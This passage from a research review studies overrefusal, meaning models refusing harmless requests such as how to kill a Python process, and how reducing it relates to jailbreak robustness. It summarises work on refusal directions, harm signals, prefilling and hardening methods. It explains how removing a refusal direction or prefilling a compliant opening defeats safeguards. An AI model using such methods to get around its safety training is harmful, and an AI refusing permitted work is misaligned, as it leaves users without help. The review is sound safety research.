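Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At a threshold of 1, the model refuses 1 − Φ(1), or 15.9%, of harmless requests. It answers Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of plain harmful requests and Φ(−1), or 15.9%, of attacked ones. The table compares this starting point with three ways of reducing overrefusal.

| Change to the model | Harmless requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Attacked requests answered |
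|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 1) | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Threshold raised to 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Threshold 2, harmful means raised to 4 and 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Threshold 2, only the plain harmful mean raised to 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

Raising the threshold alone increases the share of plain harmful requests answered by 13.6 percentage points and the share of attacked ones by 34.1 points. The jailbreak lowers many requests' scores to just above the old threshold, so a modest increase in the threshold lets them through. A developer who tested only plain requests would measure less than half of the increase that occurs under attack. The gap depends on the attack's strength. An attack strong enough to give harmful requests a mean score of 0 would succeed 84.1% of the time at the old threshold and 97.7% at the new one, a rise of only 13.6 points.

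A model that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming easier to jailbreak. If training raises the mean scores of both plain and attacked harmful requests by 1, the model refuses as many of them at the higher threshold as it did at the lower one before training, and overrefusal still falls to 2.3%. The separation d′ between harmless and harmful requests rises from 3 to 4 for plain requests and from 2 to 3 for attacked ones.

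The last row is the most worrying for a developer. Overrefusal falls and the model handles plain harmful requests as well as before, but attack success triples. This might happen if the safety data contained no disguised requests. Weakening the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues identified could also have a hidden drawback. Harmful requests contain the same harmless phrases, so their scores might fall too.

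*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) similarly describes jailbreaks and overrefusals as opposite errors around one safety boundary, and looks for that boundary in models' internal representations. The threshold model makes the stronger assumptions that a single score controls refusal, that attacks work by lowering this score, and that the language model determines whether to refuse before it starts to answer. Experiments on model internals only partly support each of these assumptions.

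### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across those numbers, and a single number measures how strongly the pattern is present in a given prompt. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal.

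They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded the activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Subtracting one average from the other gave a candidate direction for each layer and position:

r = (mean activations on harmful instructions) − (mean activations on harmless instructions)

They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts, then tested it in two ways. With x as the activations and r̂ as r scaled to length 1, the interventions were:

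removing the direction: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

adding the direction: x′ = x + r

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they answered many of them when a single direction was removed from each model's internal activations. Adding the direction made them refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Some methods for reducing overrefusal deliberately edit such directions.

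Adding the refusal direction raises every request's score, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Jailbreaks seem to lower the score instead. In a preliminary analysis, Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes suppress the refusal direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that all six attacks it tested, including GCG, PAIR and persuasive rewriting, weakened the direction, by up to 83%.

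However, removing a direction is a cruder change than moving a threshold. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) found that harmless prompts don't have values near zero along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, although they come closer in a small Gemma model. Setting the value to zero therefore doesn't simply make a harmful request look harmless, and it may push the activations outside their usual range. Experiments that remove the direction are good evidence that it affects refusal, but they can't show how much robustness a model would lose from a small reduction in overrefusal.

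Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions whose positive combinations also control refusal. It found sets of up to five in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

Having several refusal directions doesn't necessarily give a developer several independent controls. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 sets of prompts, which covered safety refusals, mistaken refusals, vague questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the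 model worded its refusals.

The researchers had chosen test prompts so that each model initially refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person raised refusals to 100% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones. Strong steering pushes both rates towards 100% whichever direction it uses, so this result alone is little evidence of how well the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart. But the direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect on Llama 3 8B, raising refusals to 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of harmless ones, which is no better than moving a threshold.

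Removing directions had less uniform effects. Removing a direction calculated from one set of prompts stopped between 0% and 74% of refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the set and the model. Removing one calculated from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 70% to 87%. Refusals therefore seem to share a component but not depend on it entirely. The three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate the components more. Fine-tuning could also achieve a better trade-off than this kind of steering, because it can change how a model computes its signals rather than only add a constant to them.

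### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The threshold model uses the same score to recognize harm and to decide whether to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the fixed text that the chat format adds before the reply.

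When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for requests it answered. When it refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for harmless requests at the end of the instruction and those for refused requests just before the reply.

To test whether the two signals had different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at "No", although it could make the model refuse the instruction without the question.

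Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed the separation in 15 open models. They compared equally harmful prompts that similar numbers of other models refused. An increase of one standard deviation in the harm signal multiplied the odds of refusal by only 1.15 at the end of the instruction, but by about 4.9 just before the reply, so the activations there largely reflected the model's own decision.

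But the harm signal was not very robust. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak disguises, and the harmless ones contained alarming words or used the same kind of disguise. Even when trained on 2,000 examples of each kind, the signal ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt did so 75% of the time with the same training data. More flexible methods of reading the activations reached 81%, but so did a classifier trained on general-purpose text representations.

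These results are less encouraging than those of Zhao and colleagues, who used the harm signal to build a detector. Their detector was 75% accurate on persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the moderation classifier Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 did better than the published version of the detector on every model in the newer and broader test. So a model can contain a separate harm signal without recognizing disguised harm much better than its refusals suggest.

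The results on the reworded prompts suggest that the illustration's assumed d′ of 2 may be too optimistic. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. However, the test deliberately used difficult harmless prompts and counted refusals by keyword. An outside audit of 135 harmful prompts that the keyword list had marked as answered found that only 13 of the responses gave harmful help. The true d′ is therefore probably higher than 1.2, but the exact figure is unknown.

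### From recognition to refusal inside the network

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) traced how a model turns recognition into refusal. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the running activations.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect harm from each module's output. To measure movement towards refusal, they converted the running activations into scores for possible next words, before and after each module acted. They then calculated:

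refusal evidence = log(total weight on refusal words) − log(total weight on compliant words)

A module contributes selectively to refusal if it raises this figure more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

The team compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into chat models. The classifiers could already detect harm before this training, most easily from attention in the early layers, and did no better overall afterwards. But the MLPs' selective contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive part of that contribution before training and 64% after it. Changing the early attention outputs shifted refusal evidence, but restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift. Recognizing harm therefore seems to affect refusal largely through these later MLPs.

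On this evidence, safety training mostly strengthens a model's response to harm it could already detect. Refusal-reduction tuning could weaken that response, which would resemble raising the threshold. It could also make harmless requests produce a weaker harm signal. Weng and colleagues' results suggest this second approach could help somewhat, because the harmless XSTest questions that models refused had stronger harm signals than those they answered, though weaker ones than plain harmful requests.

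### Attacks that one score cannot describe

If a model's recognition of harm is separate from its refusal, an attack can suppress refusal without hiding the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that adversarial wording weakened both kinds of signal in a Gemma model, but weakened the refusal signals more.

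In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN, a template that gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. CodeAttack suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. PAIR suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. A simple threshold on the refusal signal can't explain why PAIR still succeeded.

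Weng and colleagues classified PAIR differently. In the three models they studied, PAIR prompts kept more of the harm signal than prompts from ReNeLLM, another rewriting attack, but produced little refusal evidence. The two teams used different models and measured the signals at different points in the network, so it is too early to say which signal a given attack suppresses in general.

A practical test suggests that the distinction is useful all the same. Weng and colleagues built a system that reads both signals before the model replies and decides whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They tested it on jailbreaks that had worked and harmless prompts that models had refused:

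| Reminder | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Always safety | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Always helpfulness | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Chosen from the harm signal | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Chosen from refusal evidence | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Chosen from both | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Comparison with the first row exaggerates the benefit of every reminder, because the researchers selected prompts on which the models had already failed. Even the helpfulness reminder reduced jailbreak success. In the fairer comparison, among the last three rows, combining the two reminders produced fewer errors of both kinds than using either alone.

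Researchers can also use the distinction in training. Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B so that harmful requests would activate both signals together. Average attack success fell from 43% to 9%, while refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 11% to 3.5%. The success rate of CodeAttack, which produces little of either signal, fell only from 35% to 29%. The team did not test attacks designed to defeat the new training.

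### Shallow safety alignment

A threshold model also assumes that the decision to refuse settles the whole response. In practice, each token of the response depends on what comes before it. Qi and colleagues, whom both Mishra and colleagues and Weng and colleagues cite, found that safety tuning can have most of its effect on the first few tokens of the reply. This is known as shallow safety alignment. Its consequence is easiest to see by splitting the chance of a harmful answer into two parts:

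P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a compliant opening 0.1% of the time, and continues with harmful content in 90% of those cases. A plain request then succeeds about 0.09% of the time, but prefilling the compliant opening raises this to 90%, because the model no longer has to produce the opening itself.

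Weng and colleagues found internal evidence of this pattern in six models that can reason before answering. Harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs contributed little selective refusal evidence at the points measured there. Their median contribution then jumped to 16.8 on the logarithmic scale above at the start of the answer, compared with 13.9 at the same point with reasoning turned off.

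The signals can also return too late. Chua and colleagues measured activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers and found that both harm and refusal signals became strong again under DAN and PAIR, even though the model kept complying. Under CodeAttack, both signals recovered only moderately.

If refusal-reduction tuning changes only the opening of a response, it may greatly increase the success of attacks that must get the model to produce a compliant opening, but barely change the success of prefilling attacks, which supply one. A prefilling test would then miss the loss of robustness. However, Xue and colleagues reported small increases in prefilling success after changing their harmless training data. Unless those increases are noise, the training must also have affected how the model continued after the opening.

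Teaching a model to refuse partway through an answer can increase overrefusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that such training raised one model's overrefusal on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered it to 18.0%, with only a small loss of safety. The model was tested on the remaining XSTest prompts, so the improvement might be smaller on questions that differ more from the training examples. Still, the result suggests that much of the added overrefusal came from the choice of training examples rather than from learning to refuse partway through.

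### Robustness and excessive invariance

Research on image classifiers offers a more formal reason to expect a trade-off. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when an image is altered in a way that doesn't affect its meaning, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes.

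Developers often make classifiers robust by training them to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of the original. But the distance between two images in pixels doesn't determine whether they mean the same thing. If the fixed distance is less than the smallest change that turns a picture of a 3 into another digit, a larger change that still leaves a 3 may fool the classifier. If the distance is greater, the classifier must call some pictures of other digits a 3.

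Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change up to a set size. They then made changes within that size that altered which digit people saw. The classifier's answer matched people's for only 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies invariance to refusal. It describes a jailbreak as a rewording that removes the refusal but keeps the harmful intent, and its method trains a model to refuse the disguised request as it would the plain one. Many overrefusals look like the opposite error, as when a model refuses XSTest's question about killing a Python process as it would one about killing a person. Training a model to ignore changes of wording might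 increase such overrefusals, and training it to respond to small innocent changes might give attackers more ways to disguise a request.

This is only an analogy for language models. The trade-off for images comes from a measure of distance that doesn't match meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfectly matching measure is as hard as solving the classification task, but they argue that adding suitable training examples may reduce both errors. For refusal, those examples would include disguised harmful requests and harmless requests with similar wording.

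*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) derives a trade-off for language models between safety and usefulness when every "refusal-escape direction" is eliminated, meaning every direction of change that lets a harmful prompt escape refusal. The result depends on smoothness assumptions, which are most natural within regions where the model's discrete choices, such as which units are active, stay fixed. Because the result concerns removing every such direction, it doesn't show how much robustness a model would lose from a modest reduction in overrefusal.

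*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves another theoretical limit, this one on filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), an attacker can produce adversarial prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. This version of the theorem relies on a specially constructed model that shares a secret key with the attacker. It rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but ordinary models may still be able to get much better at telling harmful prompts from innocent ones.

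## Experiments that harden a model and measure overrefusal

Several teams have run the reverse experiment, in which they harden a model by training it further to resist jailbreaks and then check how many harmless prompts it refuses. Overrefusal usually rises, but the increase varies so much between methods that much of it looks avoidable.

### Five ways to harden a model

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) addresses shallow safety alignment by adding training examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. The model learns to recover from a compliant opening.

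Continuous adversarial training (CAT) attacks the model during training. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, shift the embeddings of a harmful request by a small amount, in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most probable. They then adjust the model's weights so that it refuses anyway:

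loss = −log P(refusal | shifted request) + log P(harmful answer | shifted request) − log P(helpful answer | ordinary request)

The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real text, but finding them takes only 20 passes through the model. R2D2, an earlier method from Mazeika and colleagues, runs the GCG attack during training and needs about 2,570 passes per attack. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the last term of the loss because without it the model could learn to refuse everything. The loss therefore contains a trade-off, and the developer sets the weights.

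Latent adversarial training (LAT) works like CAT but shifts the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) shifted these activations at four layers spread through the network.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which randomly removes the refusal direction at different layers and tokens while training the model to refuse. This imitates what a successful jailbreak does inside the model, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. DeepRefusal also uses harmful prefixes.

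Circuit breakers are meant to stop a model from producing harmful text even after it fails to refuse. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) record the model's activations on harmful answers, then train it until its activations on the same text are perpendicular to the original ones. A second part of the loss keeps activations on harmless conversations unchanged. When an attack gets past the refusal, the model often produces gibberish.

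### Overrefusal in the developers' own tests

Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT barely increased overrefusal. They had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and Llama 3 8B complied with 100% of these before LAT and 99.8% after. In a later test on XSTest, described below, the same model's compliance fell from 98% to 60% after LAT. The harmless requests in the first test were evidently too easy to reveal the overrefusal.

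Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, mostly commands, that share the grammar of HarmBench's harmful ones. After CAT, compliance with these requests fell from 97.5% to 95% for Llama 2 7B, but from 97.5% to 65% for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. Phi-3 also became no more resistant to PAIR, which succeeded on 40% of harmful requests before and after training. The team then tried a variant that trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer and penalizes it for drifting from its original behaviour. Phi-3 trained this way complied with 90% of the harmless requests, and GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every harmful one. The samples are small (40 requests each), but the version with fewer mistaken refusals was also more robust to those three attacks.

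R2D2 did worst, complying with only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the researchers phrased it as a polite question. Polite phrasing also worked for 12.5% of harmful requests, while GCG succeeded on none. The model had partly learned to refuse commands, which caused overrefusal and made it vulnerable to harmful requests phrased politely. Better training examples could fix both problems. R2D2 scored a normal 61.7% on a standard knowledge test, which didn't reveal these problems because it bypasses the chat format.

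Xie, Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring a dose-response curve. They trained Llama 3 8B with different probabilities of removing the refusal direction and measured overrefusal on 200 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | GCG success | CodeAttack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals without harmful prefixes | 39.5% | 62% | 58.8% |
| Harmful prefixes, probability 0 | 20.0% | 50% | 46.7% |
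| Probability 0.1 | 22.0% | 34% | 14.0% |
| Probability 0.3 | 23.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| Probability 0.5 | 28.5% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Probability 0.7 | 40.5% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Probability 1 | 49.5% | 0% | 0.4% |

Adding harmful prefixes to the refusal training lowered overrefusal and both attack success rates. Raising the probability from there to 0.5 made the model much more robust but increased overrefusal by 8.5 points. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased overrefusal by another 21 points and lowered GCG's success rate by only two points. Lowering the probability from 1 to 0.5 would therefore greatly reduce overrefusal with almost no loss of robustness, but going much below 0.5 would remove most of the protection against GCG.

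### Fail-closed alignment

The fullest comparison is in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, where Coalson and Hong test four of these methods and add their own. Because removing a single refusal direction can stop most refusals, they want a model that goes on refusing when any one of its refusal mechanisms fails. They build it as follows:

1. Search for a refusal direction in the current model's activations.
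2. Put it on a list with the directions from earlier rounds, and remove all of them from the activations at every layer and token.
3. With those directions missing, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. It can succeed only by developing another way to refuse.
4. In the same training run, but with the directions left in place, train the model to respond to 4,700 harmless prompts as the original model did. Of these, 200 come from XSTest and the rest are ordinary instructions.
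5. Repeat for ten rounds, then keep the version with the lowest ASR on 50 separate harmful requests.

In symbols, with h as the activations and Q as a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

total loss = (refusal loss using h′) + λ × (divergence from the original model on harmless prompts)

The number λ sets the weight given to harmless behaviour, and the main experiments use λ = 1. The procedure worked as intended on Llama 3 8B, where removing all ten directions at once raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. When Coalson and Hong instead trained the model with only the newest direction removed in each round, removing all ten at once raised the rate to 97%.

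They hardened five models and attacked each with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench (100 for GCG on the largest model). They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from scratch against every defended version. The other three attacks were hand-written templates, persuasive rewriting and FlipAttack, which scrambles the words in a request and has the model put them back in order. The HarmBench classifier judged the responses. In each cell below, the first figure is compliance with harmless XSTest prompts and the second is the average ASR over the six attacks.

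| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% / 14.2% | 98% / 10.9% | 98% / 40.9% | 100% / 47.5% | 94% / 28.5% |
| Refusal training with prefixes | 30% / 2.2% | 26% / 2.2% | 40% / 2.6% | 100% / 39.6% | 98% / 9.0% |
| CAT | 20% / 8.8% | 18% / 3.0% | 64% / 3.4% | 72% / 6.6% | 58% / 1.0% |
| LAT | 10% / 1.3% | 60% / 2.0% | 76% / 3.3% | 74% / 3.2% | 86% / 0.6% |
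| DeepRefusal | 60% / 1.9% | 70% / 1.8% | 34% / 2.5% | 62% / 7.4% | 72% / 2.7% |
| Fail-closed | 46% / 1.0% | 92% / 0.5% | 88% / 1.1% | 76% / 4.6% | 96% / 1.1% |

Hardening lowered XSTest compliance in 22 of the 25 cases. On Llama 3 8B, compliance fell from 98% to 26% with refusal training and 18% with CAT, but only to 92% with the fail-closed method, which also had the lowest ASR. The more harmless prompts a hardened version of Llama 3 answered, the harder it was to jailbreak, which is the reverse of a trade-off. But on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen, refusal training did not reduce compliance and gave the weakest protection.

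A developer who tested only ordinary requests would miss much of the overrefusal. After refusal training, Llama 3 still complied with 96.8% of 1,000 ordinary instructions but refused about three quarters of the XSTest prompts.

The fail-closed method lowered Llama 2's compliance from 72% to 46%, and FlipAttack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B. The method's average ASR across all models was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for LAT, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.051). The paper's headline compliance rate of 88.5% averages XSTest with the ordinary instructions. On XSTest alone, average compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%.

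The six-attack average excludes two stronger attacks, best-of-N and prefilling. Best-of-N, which tries up to 7,200 randomly altered copies of each request, succeeded on 14% of requests to the fail-closed Llama 2 and 12% to the fail-closed small Gemma, down from 98% and 82% for the original models. Prefilling still succeeds on most requests to the fail-closed Llama 3. Xie, Zhang and colleagues measured a prefilling success rate of only 0.4% against Llama 3 trained with DeepRefusal, probably because DeepRefusal trains on prefixes. The version of Llama 3 with the least overrefusal is therefore seriously vulnerable to prefilling, but different training data might fix this specific weakness.

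### More weight on harmless prompts

In an experiment that bears more directly on reducing overrefusal, Coalson and Hong trained Gemma 2 2B with values of λ from 0 to 2. Compliance rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, and the average ASR over four attacks rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. The original model's ASR on those attacks was 54.8%, so the most compliant version kept about 97% of the reduction in ASR. Most of the change came below λ = 1.

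A rise of 1.7 points is small compared with a gain of 53.7 points in compliance, but an attacker who can try many times may benefit more than these figures suggest. The compliance rates also appear to combine XSTest with ordinary instructions, as elsewhere in the paper. If so, the λ = 0 version must have refused at least 18% of ordinary instructions. That makes it a poor starting point for comparison, because no company would release such a model and its easiest refusals can be removed with little loss of jailbreak resistance.

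Other changes to the recipe reduced overrefusal without a comparable loss of robustness. When Coalson and Hong trained a small set of added weights, equal to about 5% of Gemma 2 9B's parameters, instead of the whole model, combined compliance rose from 86.1% to 94.4% and the ASR stayed within about 0.6 points. Training the small Gemma on its own answers instead of another model's lowered the ASR and raised compliance. Coalson and Hong suggest that another model's answers teach irrelevant features of style. On Granite 4.1 8B, a 2026 model from IBM, the fail-closed method cut the average ASR from 46.0% to 1.9% and raised XSTest compliance from 94% to 100%. DeepRefusal cut the ASR further, to 0.7%, but compliance dropped to 38%.

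The XSTest figures come from only 50 prompts, so each prompt counts for two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for 92% compliance runs from about 81% to 97%. A fall from 98% to 92% is a difference of three prompts and could be chance, but a fall from 98% to 26% is far too large for that. The fail-closed method's training data included the other 200 safe XSTest prompts, which cover the same ten types of question. CAT and LAT used ordinary conversations instead, according to their developers, so part of the method's lead over them could come from training on similar questions. DeepRefusal is a fairer comparison because it also trains on XSTest and OR-Bench examples, and it was 22 points behind the fail-closed method on Llama 3.

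Coalson and Hong detect refusals by keyword, which can miscount them when training changes how a model words its refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that keywords overcount refusals for some newer models and undercount them for others. Over a large set of prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by keyword and 20.9% according to language-model judges. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 7.0% and 11.5%. The paper also found that current models refuse at most 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15% to 45% of FalseReject prompts, so a hardened model could pass XSTest and still refuse many harder prompts.

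Attack success rates from different teams also can't be combined into one ranking. For Llama 3 8B after refusal training with harmful prefixes, GCG succeeded on 8.5% of requests in Coalson and Hong's test and 50% in Xie, Zhang and colleagues' test.

### Defences outside the weights

*You Can’t Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven defences on seven models. One defence filters out prompts with improbable text, four alter the prompt or add instructions to it, and two fine-tune the model. The team used six attacks to turn AdvBench requests into about 3,000 attack prompts, and measured overrefusal with 500 PHTest prompts. The next table gives some of the results. Its ASR figures are averages of the published rates for the six attacks.

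| Model and defence | PHTest prompts refused | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no defence | 9% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, safety reminder | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, examples of refusals | 13% | 11% |
| Vicuna 7B, no defence | 11% | 56% |
| Vicuna 7B, SafeUnlearn fine-tuning | 40% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B, CST fine-tuning | 95% | 3% |

On GPT-4 Turbo, a reminder to behave safely gave the same protection as a few examples of refusals, but it raised overrefusal by 13 points, compared with four for the examples. Fine-tuning Vicuna to unlearn harmful knowledge made attacks succeed far less often but nearly quadrupled overrefusal. After CST, a method that fine-tunes on synthetic safety preferences, Llama 3 refused almost every PHTest prompt and was no harder to jailbreak. Llama 3 had little room to improve on these attacks, but the result shows that a model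 can overrefuse much more without any gain in measured robustness.

Some defenses also made Llama 2 less accurate on ordinary tasks. On 570 multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 31% to 3% with the examples of refusals, and to 2% with a specially tuned prefix. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 77% to 82% with either the examples or the reminder. Answers had to follow a required format to count as correct, so these scores don't measure knowledge alone. Mistral 7B improved from 18% to 50% after unlearning, mainly because it began to use the format.

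The overrefusal rates are hard to compare with those from XSTest. Half of the PHTest prompts are labeled "controversial," and some developers would want a model to refuse them. Mai and colleagues also count a partial refusal as a refusal. When a partial refusal follows an attack, they count the attack as successful, so a model that hedges is penalized on both measures.

### Circuit breakers under later attacks

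Circuit breakers interrupt harmful output instead of making refusal more likely, so they might avoid overrefusal, and in the original evaluation they mostly did. Refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B. Average ASR over ten tests, including one with plain requests, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama. Zou, Phan and colleagues included XSTest in the data on which they trained the model to stay unchanged, so WildChat is the better check for overrefusal, although few of its prompts are likely to look harmful.

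The team also compared defences at equal overrefusal, which few others do. They built classifiers that monitor the model's activations and stop the answer when they detect harm, and set the threshold so that the refusal rate on WildChat roughly matched that of circuit breakers. All three versions of Llama 3 had a refusal rate of 6.2%, and the average ASR over five tests was 3.1% with circuit breakers, 6.8% with a small neural network classifier and 9.0% with a linear classifier. Nobody designed attacks to fool the classifiers, so their true ASR could be higher.

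Later attacks reduced the apparent benefit. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) attacked the same two models by optimizing the prompt's embeddings, as Zou, Phan and colleagues had done. With a better-tuned attack and several generated answers per attempt, the attack success rate rose from the reported 15.7% and 9.6% to 100% on both models. The attack also broke every undefended model in the test. It requires the model's weights, so it matters mainly for open-weight models.

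CodeAttack needs no such access. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that it succeeded on 45.7% of requests to Llama 3 with circuit breakers, compared with 87.1% for the original model. On Llama 2, the defence only lowered the success rate from 49.0% to 42.1%. GCG did no better than before on Llama 3, succeeding on 0% of requests, although Beyer and colleagues broke a similar model more often by sampling more answers. The gain in robustness shrinks as attacks improve, but the increase in overrefusal doesn't depend on the attack, so early evaluations can make hardening look more worthwhile than it is.

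### Why the finding does not run backwards

Even if hardening raises overrefusal, reducing overrefusal doesn't necessarily undo the hardening. In the threshold model from the previous section, suppose that a developer hardens a language model by lowering its refusal threshold from 1 to 0, and later wants to bring overrefusal back to where it started. The developer could raise the threshold again, which would undo the hardening, or could keep it at 0 and train the model to give harmless prompts lower harm scores.

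| Model | Harmless requests refused | Attacked requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| After hardening | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Threshold then raised back to 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Harmless scores lowered by 1 instead | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Both repairs remove the same amount of overrefusal, but only raising the threshold loses the robustness. A hardening experiment measures the change from the first row to the second, which is the same in both cases, so developers can't use it to predict which of the last two rows they will get. Real tuning could also produce a result between those two rows if it lowers the scores of some attacked requests as well.

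Hardening also changes more than one thing at a time. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on refusals alone raises the refusal rate on harmful requests close to its maximum but destroys the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This overrefusal comes from a lack of training examples showing where refusal should stop, and adding them needn't weaken whatever else the model learned. R2D2's refusal of commands is similarly accidental. In DeepRefusal below a probability of 0.5, by contrast, the same training pressure produced both the overrefusal and the resistance to GCG.

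The order of training may also matter. Coalson and Hong included harmless prompts throughout the hardening, so the model developed its new refusal mechanisms while also being trained to stay helpful. A developer who tunes a model after it has been hardened could weaken those mechanisms without noticing, even with the same prompts. In these experiments, no one took a hardened model, trained it to refuse less, and then attacked it again.

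## Experiments that retrain a model to refuse less

The most direct test is to train two versions of a model, one of which refuses fewer harmless requests, and then try to jailbreak both. Several teams have run experiments close to this. Some found no loss of resistance and others found a clear loss, largely because they used different baselines and training examples. Few of them tested the tuned models against strong attacks.

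### Look-alike prompts with reasoned answers

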